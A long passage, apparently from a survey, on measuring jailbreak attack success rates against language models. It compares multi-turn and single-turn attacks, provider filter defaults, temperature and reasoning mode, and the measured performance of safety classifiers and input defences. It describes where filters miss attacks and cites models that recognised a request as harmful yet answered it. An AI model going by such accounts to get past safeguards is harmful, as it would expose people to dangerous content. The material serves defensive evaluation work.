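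Wei and colleagues caution, "Recovering an attack is different from discovering it." The attacker may have needed feedback from the deleted turns to work out what to ask, even if the target didn't need to see them. The exact ratio also depends on the judge, the tolerance and chance. A chance success with a short sequence makes the horizon look shorter, and a chance refusal makes it look longer. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays to reduce this noise.

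Both studies looked at existing attacks. A comparison of complete attack methods, also by He and colleagues, is closer to an attacker's situation, and its results depend heavily on the target model. On HarmBench requests, the single-turn method AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 71.1% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B and 46.5% against Llama 3.1 8B. Four multi-turn methods that use ready-made procedures did worse on both models. But against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the three single-turn methods each succeeded less than 4% of the time, while the multi-turn methods succeeded between 6.9% and 40.9% of the time.

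Feedback doesn't seem to explain the gpt-oss-20b result. PAIR, one of the single-turn methods, also rewrites its prompt repeatedly in response to the target's replies, yet it succeeded only 3.1% of the time against that model. Against Llama 3.1 8B, PAIR did about as well as the better multi-turn methods, so conversation history may matter much more for some models than for others. But the methods differ in many other ways, and one of them could have found a kind of request that gpt-oss-20b handles badly.

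The evidence that extra attempts matter is stronger than the evidence that conversation history does, because Zhang and colleagues changed the budget while keeping the attacks and requests the same. A multi-turn ASR reported without its budget and judge therefore shows very little about the effect of conversation itself. But it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference between single-turn and multi-turn ASR to extra attempts, because the deletion and replay studies suggest that many successful attacks use earlier turns, and the gpt-oss-20b scores are hard to reproduce with single prompts. It is still unclear how many points history adds to ASR.

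### A matched test of conversation history

To measure the effect of history, a tester would need to give the attacker the same goals, the same number of queries and the same judge, with and without the conversation. Song and colleagues matched the goals but used different attack writers for the two formats. A better design would use one attacker model throughout and vary only what it and the target can see:

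| Condition | Attacker sees earlier replies | Target sees earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Blind attempts | No | No |
| New chat each time | Yes | No |
| One conversation | Yes | Yes |

In the new-chat condition, the attacker keeps a record of its attempts and the target's replies, but sends each message in a new chat. Comparing this condition with blind attempts shows how much the attacker gains from seeing the replies. Any further difference when the attack runs in one conversation comes from the target having the earlier messages in its context.

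The attacker should know whether the target remembers earlier exchanges. Without that memory, a message such as "now expand the second point" is useless, and an attacker that kept sending such messages would make history look more valuable than it is. The tester also has to decide whether the attacker may paste earlier exchanges into a new chat. This would restore the history in another form, so it is simplest to forbid it in the main test and study it separately.

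Every message to the target, including retries, should count towards the query budget. If the limit is ten, for example, the tester records the share of goals achieved after one query, after two, and so on up to ten. New chats and a single conversation are identical at the first query, so their success rates there should match apart from chance. If they don't, something is wrong with the setup. From the second query onwards, a higher success rate for the conversation would be evidence that history helps the attacker, while a higher rate for new chats would suggest that earlier refusals make the target more likely to refuse again.

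The tester should compare the conditions at the same number of queries allowed, not the same conversation length, because length depends on whether the attack succeeds. In the attacks analysed in *PsychoPass* (2026), successful attempts stopped after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attempt ran to the limit of eight. The longest conversations therefore mostly failed, which someone sorting them by length might misread as evidence that long conversations are safe.

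The judge should score the replies only after all the attacks have finished, without being told which condition they came from. It should be given the goal and all the target's replies for that goal, so it can detect harm spread over several answers in any condition. People should then check a sample from each condition for false positives and false negatives. A separate program should signal the attacker to stop, using the same rules in every condition.

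The test would need many goals. Suppose that 15% of goals succeed only in conversation and 5% only in new chats, a true difference of 10 percentage points. With 159 goals, the number in MT-JailBench, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 points, enough to detect the difference but not to measure it well. With 1,000 goals, it would be just under 3 points. The tester should also repeat the experiment on several models, since a result for Llama 3.1 8B might not hold for gpt-oss-20b.

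## How provider settings change the result

Two teams can use the same goals, query limits and judge and still get different results from one model, because they ran it with different settings. Chouldechova and colleagues write these settings as φ. At least five of them can change an attack success rate (ASR). Two are the system prompt and the sampling temperature, and the other three are:

- A safety threshold sets how likely or how severe a harm must be before a filter blocks the text.
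- Reasoning mode, also called thinking mode, makes the model write out intermediate steps before it answers.
- A guardrail tier is the set of protections that a provider applies to a particular product or type of account.

Cisco wants AI companies to document how such settings affect safety, alongside the capability scores they already publish.

### Defaults at Google, Microsoft and Mistral

Providers choose very different default settings. Google's *Safety settings*, part of the Gemini API documentation, lists five filters that developers can adjust, all of which are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Microsoft turns several filters on by default for the OpenAI models it offers through its Azure cloud service. Mistral AI leaves the choice to its customers, and its *Moderation & Guardrailing* explains how to add filters to a single request or to a reusable agent.

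| | Gemini API (2.5 and later) | Azure OpenAI | Mistral API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable content filters | Off | On, with a medium severity threshold for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm | Only if the developer adds them |
| Jailbreak check | Off | On | Only if the developer adds it |
| Text the content filters inspect when on | Prompts and responses | Prompts and responses | Prompts only |

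If a tester sent the same prompts to all three at default settings, only the Azure model would be behind these filters. A lower ASR on Azure could come from the filters, the model or both. The same OpenAI model could also score differently on Azure than on OpenAI's own API.

None of the four content categories in Azure's default filters is specifically about malware or fraud, so blocking a request for either would depend more on the jailbreak check and the model's own refusals. Microsoft trained the content filters on eight languages and warns that their quality may vary in others, so they may be less reliable against attacks that translate a request into another language.

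Defaults can also change over time. An earlier version of Google's documentation gave the default as blocking content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe, so two papers could both report "Gemini API, default settings" and have tested opposite configurations. Google's *Safety and content filters*, written for Google Cloud customers, gives two defaults on one page. The main text says the filters are off from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but a later section labels blocking at medium and above as the default. Testers can avoid the ambiguity by setting every threshold themselves.

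The API and the consumer app can differ too. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) describes the moderation tool it released to developers as the same one that powers moderation in its chat app, Le Chat. A prompt that Le Chat blocks might therefore reach the model through the API, where the developer has to request moderation. The announcement is almost two years old and doesn't give Le Chat's thresholds. The tool had nine categories then and has eleven now, so comparing the app and the API today would require new tests of both.

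Some testers can't choose the settings they want. Google restricts one of its no-blocking options to certain users, and Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* tells government customers to apply for modified filters. OpenAI uses a more conservative model for cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. The same test script could therefore produce different results when run from two accounts.

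#### Counting blocked requests

When a provider's filter blocks a request, the tester often gets an error message instead of a refusal written by the model. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful prompts and receives 70 harmful answers, 630 refusals and 300 filter errors. The attack success rate (ASR) is 7% if the errors count as failed attacks, but 10% if the tester discards them as technical faults.

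It can be reasonable to count filter errors as failed attacks, which measures the system behind the API, or to discard them, which measures the model on the prompts that reached it. Those prompts may not be typical, since the filter has removed the ones it rated most suspicious.

Requests can also fail for reasons unrelated to harmful content. Mistral lets developers block every request while its moderation service is down, so a test during an outage could give an attack success rate of zero. Testers should save the error codes and report filter blocks separately from other failures.

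### Temperature and the average success rate

A language model gives each possible next token a score, z. At temperature T, it picks token i with probability

exp(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature makes the model stick to its highest-scoring token, while a high one gives the others more of a chance. For a simplified example, suppose the model's first token settles whether it refuses or complies. It complies with one harmful request 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, and with another 90% of the time:

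| | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request the model usually refuses | 0% | 1.2% | 10% | 25% |
| Request the model usually answers | 100% | 98.8% | 90% | 75% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Temperature greatly changes the result for each request but not the average, much as Chouldechova and colleagues found with Llama 2. If most requests resembled the first row, the average would rise with temperature.

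*The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that attack success rate (ASR) is sensitive to temperature, which most papers neither fix nor report. In its hypothetical example, a jailbreak succeeds 10% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 40% of the time at 1. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a test fully repeatable, because some models still gave varying outputs.

### Reasoning mode on Grok 4.1 Fast

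Conley and Chang tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and on, using the same testing process:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn ASR | 34.15% | 23.98% | −10.17 |
| Multi-turn ASR | 88.30% | 43.47% | −44.83 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the differences between the modes. With 2,006 single prompts in each mode, the 95% margin of error for the single-turn difference is about 3 points. If we conservatively assume that every attack within a conversation had the same outcome and that each mode had only 97 conversations, the average per model in the study, the margin for the multi-turn difference is about 12 points.

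Reasoning also changes how much worse Grok does in multi-turn tests than in single-turn ones. The gap is 54 points with reasoning off and 19 with it on, so two evaluators who each tested a different mode would reach very different conclusions about how much multi-turn testing matters for this model.

The relevant score depends on who controls the reasoning setting. For a company that runs a customer service bot with reasoning always on, it is 43.47%. An attacker with direct API access can turn reasoning off, so 88.30% is more relevant in that case.

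Conley and Chang treat the two configurations as one model with a single flag changed, which makes this the cleanest comparison in their study. But xAI could also have used different hidden instructions or filters in each mode, so an outsider who observes the flag's effect may not know everything the flag changes.

#### Studies that found the opposite

*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2025) found that reasoning usually made single-turn jailbreaks more successful, so the Grok result doesn't show that reasoning makes models safer in general. The best evidence comes from four small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, because users can turn their thinking on and off. Yang ran four attacks on each model with requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, which gives 32 comparisons. Thinking raised the ASR in 29 of them, lowered it in two and made no difference in one. Both decreases involved the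 same attack on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. On the largest model, with AdvBench requests, thinking raised the ASR of GCG from 0.8% to 9.2% and that of AutoDAN, another automated attack, from 22.9% to 40.2%.

The 32 comparisons may not all be independent. AutoDAN has almost exactly the same scores on AdvBench and HarmBench for all four models. Because the two benchmarks use different sets of requests, a copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. Without AutoDAN's HarmBench scores, thinking still raised the ASR in 25 of 28 comparisons.

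Another possible problem is that the judges may have read the model's reasoning along with its answer, as one of Yang's examples of a harmful response suggests by including both. If so, thinking gave each model more text that could be judged harmful. Users of a commercial product that hides the reasoning would not see that text.

Yang also compared two reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary Llama and Qwen models. GCG succeeded on AdvBench 39.0% of the time against the reasoning version of Llama 8B and 0.2% against Llama 3 8B Instruct. This is weaker evidence about reasoning mode because the two models were trained differently, and the extra training could have made the model refuse less often whether or not it reasoned before answering.

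In the harmful answers Yang examined, the models had often recognised that the request was harmful but answered anyway for "educational purposes". Reasoning gives a model more chances to notice a problem, but also to justify ignoring it. Training may determine which effect is stronger. OpenAI trains its models to consult a safety policy in their reasoning, and a small model without such training might benefit less from reasoning.

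Two studies of related tasks also give little support to a general claim that reasoning helps. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that turning on thinking made attacks on Qwen-Flash more successful in nearly all scenarios. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), a limited amount of thinking did not make any tested model better at recognising attacks. Evaluators should therefore test each mode that users can select.

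### What protective system prompts and stricter thresholds cost

Hardened settings can lower ASR by making the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. Researchers therefore also need to count wrongly refused requests under the same settings used to measure ASR, as *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) does.

Refusal rates also need a baseline. In one paper, without the defence under test, the model RWKV-6 refused 32.0% of a set of harmless but sensitive requests, and Zamba2 refused 3.0%. The defence changed neither figure. A reader who saw only RWKV-6's 32.0% with the defence on might blame the defence for refusals that the model already made.

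*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) recommends testing the same items in harmful and harmless forms, with and without the transformation that disguises them. If a new system prompt raises refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 98% and refusals of their harmless versions from 5% to 60%, the attack success rate improves from 10% to 2%, but the model has become much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

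#### Protective system prompts

Mistral used to recommend a short protective system prompt, which developers could turn on with one flag. Mistral AI's *Safe Prompt* reports that, with this prompt on, the company's models declined every request in a set of adversarial prompts from the community. To show that the models remained useful, Mistral gives their answers to one harmless question about how to "kill" a computer process. Two models answered correctly, but one question can't establish a rate of wrongful refusals. Mistral has since deprecated the flag and tells developers to use its guardrails instead.

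A harder test lets the attacker adapt to the system prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested Vicuna-7B with a system prompt that encourages refusal, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another public collection. With that prompt in place, their automated attack tried many versions of each request, kept those most likely to make the model start complying, and recombined them over 30 rounds.

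Without any defence, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The protective prompt did not change this rate by more than the margin of error. Alotaibi and Ahmed also combined the prompt with six other safeguards, and the full set wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% they had estimated from tests of each safeguard alone. Neither figure shows how much the prompt itself contributed to these refusals.

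The protective prompt may have failed to stop the attack partly because it mainly affects the first words of the model's reply, and the attack searched for text that changes those same words. Mistral's result may look so much better because its set of prompts was fixed and could not adapt in this way, but the models were also different.

Vicuna-7B dates from 2023 and has weak refusal training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it partly because they couldn't compare defences on a model that the attack rarely broke. A current commercial model might follow a protective prompt much more reliably. Checking this would require a separate test with an adaptive attack and harmless requests.

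#### Stricter thresholds

The trade-off for filters depends on the threshold. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collects results for defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. One defence wrongly flagged 0.5% to 38.9% of harmless inputs, depending on its threshold. In another study, a full set of protections raised the false-positive rate to 21.6% and cut the success rate on ordinary tasks from 93.5% to 78.4%.

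These numbers don't predict how Azure or Gemini would handle jailbreaks or harmless requests. To find out, a tester would have to run the same harmful and harmless requests at every available threshold and plot the attack success rate against the rate of wrongful refusals. Testing only one threshold can make a filter look very safe or very unlikely to block harmless requests.

The Gemini API blocks text based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. Google notes that content with a low probability of being unsafe could still be severely harmful, so even a strict threshold may miss it. A tester who reports only an overall attack success rate could overlook the dangerous answers that get through if they are rare.

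A filter's published precision can also be misleading. Mistral AI has reported a precision of 0.8 to 1.0 for its moderation categories, so at least 80% of the items flagged in each category in an internal test belonged there. But precision depends on how common harmful text is. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If half of all prompts are harmful, about 99% of the prompts it flags will be harmful. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, that figure falls to about 8%. The false-positive rate is a better guide to how many customers the filter will inconvenience.

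### Safeguards behind a closed API

A model may still have protections after a developer turns off every adjustable filter. Google's app developer guide *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. They apply to every prompt and response, and developers can't disable them.

It is still hard to tell which filters apply when testing Gemini. *Safety settings* gives child safety as an example of a harm that Google always blocks, and the Google Cloud documentation lists fixed filters for child sexual abuse material and personal information. Neither says whether the protection against cyberattacks is a separate filter or part of the model's training.

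In FAR.AI's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's API rejected nearly all the plain technical biology requests but none of the cyber ones. The API seems to have a biology filter outside the five adjustable categories and to rely mostly on the model's own refusals for cyber requests.

In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues compared existing attacks, combined parts of two into a new one and tested it on 21 open and proprietary models. They call the ASRs "system-level measurements" because scores for proprietary models may reflect safeguards in the deployment as well as the model's behaviour. Their examples of such safeguards include GPT-5's safety classifiers and Gemini 3 Pro's prompt filtering. They also list Anthropic's Petri, but it is an evaluation tool and wouldn't block an attack.

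Hidden safeguards distort comparisons between attacks less than comparisons between models. The new attack outperformed both of the attacks it draws on against 19 of the 21 models, and each of those comparisons used the same target model. But if one proprietary model has a lower ASR than another, the cause could be better refusal training or a better hidden filter. Zhang and colleagues also tested some models with reasoning and others without it, and labelled them accordingly, so the scores also reflect that setting.

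If a hidden filter only blocks text, testers who think they are testing the model alone will usually overestimate its safety. The effect of a hidden system prompt is harder to predict, because it could make the model more cautious or more compliant.

#### When "standard deployment" and "raw inference" conflict

The version of a closed model that customers normally get may include safeguards, so a study may be wrong to describe its target as both that version and the model without safeguards. Conley and Chang say they measured "base-model behavior", without system prompts or content filters, but they reached every model through its provider's API, including Gemini 3 Pro, which has protections that nobody outside Google can turn off. The same doubt applies to the commercial models in the poetry study.

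What a company should do with the result depends on whether the provider's filters were active during the test. Cisco concludes that protection "has to move outside the model", into guardrails and monitoring. If Google wasn't filtering the conversations with Gemini 3 Pro, the 73.35% multi-turn attack success rate measures the model alone, and adding a filter might help a lot. If Google was already filtering them, the successful attacks got past those filters, and adding a similar one might help much less.

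A more accurate description would be "Gemini 3 Pro through Google's API in May 2026, with no added system prompt and all adjustable filters off", if those were the settings. Only a tester who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can confirm that nothing else is acting on the prompts or responses. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others may add its own filters.

### Configuration details to record

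Someone who wants to repeat a jailbreak test or compare it with another needs to know:

- the exact model version and the dates of the test
- the provider and interface, such as an API, a cloud service or a chat app, and the type of account
- the full system prompt, or a statement that the tester sent none
- the threshold for every adjustable filter, and whether the filter scores probability, severity or both
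- whether a jailbreak check was on, and which built-in safeguards the provider discloses
- the reasoning mode and effort level, and whether the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer
- the temperature, other sampling settings, maximum response length and number of responses per prompt
- the number of filter blocks and technical errors, and how each affected the ASR
- the share of harmless requests that the system refused or blocked at the same settings

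Where the provider doesn't disclose a setting, the tester should write "unknown" instead of assuming that it was off.

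## How much filters stop of what the model lets through

If a product adds only a blocking filter, its score can be no higher than the bare model's on the same prompts. How much lower it is depends on the share of harmful answers the filter catches. In published tests, that share ranges from about one in eight to more than nine in ten.

### What each kind of filter can read

| Filter | What it reads | When it acts | What it misses by design |
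|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The prompt | Before the model answers | Harm that shows only in the answer |
| Output classifier | The answer | While the model writes, or just after | An answer whose harmful meaning depends on the prompt |
| Exchange classifier | The prompt and the answer together | Before and during the answer | Harm that a person spreads over separate chats |
| Conversation-level monitor | The whole conversation so far | After each turn | Intent that becomes clear only once the model has given the harmful answer |

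Blocking a prompt wastes little compute because the model hasn't written anything yet, but an input classifier has to predict what the answer would contain. An output classifier can check the answer itself, but chatbots usually display text as they write it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic output classifier that handles this by estimating after every token, from the text so far, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. It cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Late detection is much less useful than early detection because the user may already have read the harmful text.

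How well a filter works also depends on how a company installs it. During one of Anthropic's tests, a participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. A test of the classifier by itself would have missed the error.

### The two-stage calculation

For a filter that only blocks, a harmful answer reaches the user if the model produces it and the filter then lets it pass:

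product ASR = model ASR × Pr[ the attack passes the filter, given that it succeeded on the model ]

Suppose a model has an ASR of 43%, about the average for verse in the poetry study. A filter that stops 90% of the successful attacks lowers the product's ASR to 4.3%. If the filter was trained mostly on ordinary prose and stops only half of the unusually worded attacks, the product's ASR is 21.5%. An attacker with ten independent tries would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once in the first case and 91% in the second.

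The second factor in the formula covers successful attacks only, and filter tests often report something else, namely the share of all harmful prompts that the filter flags. Suppose a tester runs 100 attacks, the model gives harmful answers to 43, and the filter misses 10 of the 100. Multiplying 43% by 10% gives 4.3%, but the product ASR could be 10%, if all ten misses are among the 43 successes, or 0%, if none are. In general, if a is the model's ASR and b is the share of all attacks that pass the filter,

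max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ product ASR ≤ min(a, b)

Simple multiplication is right only if the filter is equally likely to miss an attack whether or not it worked on the model.

### Why a filter and a model can fail on the same inputs

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) questions the assumption that AI safety measures in general fail independently, which makes the combined risk look reassuringly low. If five safeguards each fail 1% of the time and fail independently, all five will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they share a weakness, they could all fail together in close to 1% of cases.

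A filter and a model may share several weaknesses. Many filters are language models, and their training may include the same well-known jailbreaks and leave out the same rare languages or literary styles. Buying the filter from another company may not prevent this, since *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites earlier research that measured correlated errors across language models from different vendors.

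Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the seven safeguards they put around Vicuna-7B tended to fail on the same harmful requests. How easily each request succeeded against the undefended model accounted for 71% of this association, and the rest was no larger than the variation between repeated runs of the attack. They had expected the association to arise because every safeguard relied on the same underlying model. They can't rule out a role for the shared model without testing the same safeguards on different models. Using the same judge for every safeguard may also have contributed to the association.

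This pattern means the simple multiplication underestimates how many attacks get past both the model and the filter. If the requests a model answers most readily are also the ones safeguards tend to miss, a filter will stop a smaller share of the attacks that succeed against the model than of attacks in general.

Filters that draw on different information may share fewer failures. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared two separate language-model classifiers with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. The two language models' rankings of jailbreak attempts were more alike than those of the probe and the larger language model. A weighted average of the scores from the probe and the larger language model gave a lower ASR than either alone or the two language models combined. Cunningham and colleagues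 chose the weights on the test data, which makes the result look better, but equal weights did almost as well. The attacks came from stored conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how well the pair would work against an attacker trying to defeat both.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Some of the most detailed results with filters on and off come from Anthropic, which has an interest in its own filters doing well. Its Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, are based on a "constitution", a written list of rules about which content is harmful and which is allowed. Under the rules for chemical weapons, for example, purifying restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining school chemistry is allowed. A language model without refusal training writes example prompts and answers for both categories. Anthropic then translates and rephrases the examples, adds known jailbreak styles, and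 trains an input classifier and an output classifier on the resulting data.

#### The prototype

Anthropic first put the classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to use a single method to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

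Sharma and colleagues then ran a random 10% of the participants' prompts through the same model with different safeguards. With refusal training alone, the ASR was about 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. In terms of the formula, about one in seven successful attacks passed the input classifier, and one in four of those passed the output classifier.

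The 14% should be read with caution because participants wrote these prompts to get past the classifiers. Many reworded the questions until they were hardly harmful, and even a model with no refusal training gave a successful answer only about 16% of the time. The same model would probably have a much higher ASR against attacks that ignored the filters.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat app. A company could not sell a product that refuses so much, so the prototype's security record is weak evidence of what a usable filter can stop.

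#### The usable version

For a second version of the classifiers, Anthropic added more harmless examples, reset the thresholds, used a smaller model and narrowed their coverage to chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded against a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, so they let through about one in twenty of the attacks that would have worked without them.

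The 86% is not a typical score for a model without a filter either, because Sharma and colleagues discarded prompts that didn't work on a model without safeguards. Selecting prompts this way is useful for testing a filter, because it provides many successful attacks for the filter to catch.

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the true increase is zero. The rise was more noticeable for harmless chemistry questions. When Sharma and colleagues trained the improved classifiers on the prototype's wider range of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, so the 0.38-point increase was small partly because the filter covered fewer weapons.

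In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% could not be used to predict how long the system would last, because it is an average over fixed prompts and one persistent person is enough to find a universal jailbreak.

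Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants had an automatic grader that showed when an answer was good enough, and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could keep working on the same target. Both points are fair, though the grader matters more for weapons than for other harms, since someone who jailbreaks a model to write insults can easily judge the result without one.

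#### The 2026 successor

Further testing by Anthropic showed that attackers could get past separate input and output classifiers by splitting up or disguising harmful material. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced them with an exchange classifier, then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed. In their final system, a probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The decision is then based on a weighted average of the two scores.

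This arrangement also helps reduce false refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack answered more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

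| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

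The fall in cost is large and plausible. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a model.

The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but by chance they would find one or none about 12% of the time. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that reading both sides of an exchange helps. Even so, the systems guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments during the testing.

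Testers attacked the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Testers in the two-stage system's bounty programme found none either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using considerable effort and automated tools. They might also find some for the final system.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic, which the system scored without blocking anything. Anthropic's summary describes it as the rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries that the system would have refused. That share includes any harmful queries, so false refusals are at most one query in 2,000. Anthropic also calls 0.05% an 87% drop from the original classifiers, using the 0.38 points from 2025. Compared with the 0.073% for separate classifiers in the newer tests, the drop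 is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

### Published attacks run through complete pipelines

Independent researchers have also tested how well existing attacks get past filters. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, ran ten published attacks on seven models, using 417 harmful prompts. They ran six filters on the attack prompts and, where possible, on the answers. None of the attacks was tailored to the filters.

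For most models, Xin and colleagues report the ASR without a filter and the share of all prompts that passed the filter, but not the product ASR. Their data for Mistral-7B come close to giving it, since some attacks worked on that model almost every time and left little room between the lower and upper bounds:

| Attack on Mistral-7B | Model alone | With OpenAI's moderation tool | With Llama Guard |
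|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 98% | 35–37% | 11–13% |
| TAP | 98% | 26–28% | 6–8% |
| PAIR | 94% | 12–18% | 3–9% |
| Adaptive | 99% | 0% | 0% |

Of the four attacks, Adaptive is the most successful on the model without a filter and the least successful against either filter. Its prompts are easy to recognise as attacks, but this doesn't reduce its success when there is no filter. Ranking attacks by how well they work on an unfiltered model can therefore be a poor guide to which ones threaten a product.

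The share of prompts that pass the filter is misleading when attacks mostly fail. The DeepInception attack never succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B, so its product ASR is 0%, yet 27% of its prompts passed OpenAI's moderation tool. An output filter should let refusals through, so a model that refuses often will have a high pass rate even when the filter works correctly.

The pass rates include failed attacks, which weakens one of the study's conclusions. Xin and colleagues found higher pass rates for the two Llama models, which were harder to jailbreak, and inferred that the attacks that beat them are stealthier. That is plausible and would be another reason for a filter and a model to fail together, but the Llama models' frequent refusals could explain the difference. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. In one case, a filter flagged 57% of the prompts, yet 50% are reported as passing.

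#### False refusals

Xin and colleagues paired every harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, such as a history of bomb technology. Without any jailbreak, the filters did as follows:

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| o3, used as a filter | 99% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 77% | 5% |
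| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |

PromptGuard caught nearly every jailbreak, but only because it flagged almost everything. Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried, but a filter that blocks every prompt would satisfy that conclusion. The results for o3 support it better, since o3 usually let through less than 5% of attacks. However, o3 also blocked one in seven harmless prompts and took about seven seconds per check, while Llama Guard took a small fraction of a second.

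These false-positive rates are far higher than Anthropic's 0.05% because the harmless prompts were chosen to look suspicious, while most real traffic doesn't involve dangerous topics such as bombs. Rates like these are a better guide for a hospital or a history website, where harmless questions more often look suspicious.

#### How familiar the attacks are

A filter's score also depends on whether its developers had seen similar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters on 1,300 public benchmark prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts. For Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the gap was only 6.5 points. The public prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid their purpose in context, so some of the drop may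 have occurred because the new prompts were harder, not because the filter had memorised the public ones. Either way, a company choosing by overall score would have picked the filter that coped worst with unfamiliar wording.

The judge can also distort a filter's score. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) observed that output filtering "solves" many of the benchmarks of its time. If a benchmark uses a program to decide which answers are unsafe, a developer can install that program as the filter and score a perfect 0%. A tester who used Llama Guard as both filter and judge would get the same result. Xin and colleagues avoided this by using GPT-4 as the judge and other tools as filters.

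### The August 2026 audit of input-side defences

People who run open-weight models on their own computers have to add any protection themselves, and many available tools work only on the input. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited six such defences on six open-weight models. Five of the defences are for single prompts:

- SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes with the majority result.
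- Semantic Smoothing does the same with seven reworded copies.
- Self-Denoised Smoothing hides 30% of the words and has the model fill them in again.
- Erase-and-Check deletes text from the end of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains.
- Perplexity filtering blocks text that a language model finds improbable.

The sixth is a conversation-level monitor, which the researchers tested on four-turn attacks. They took 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The attacker did not know about the defences or adapt to them.

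| Model | Single-turn ASR, no defence | Single-turn ASR, lowest to highest across five defences | Multi-turn ASR, monitor on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 0–11% | 75.7% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 28–62.5% | 59.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 11–38% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0–5% | 21.0% |
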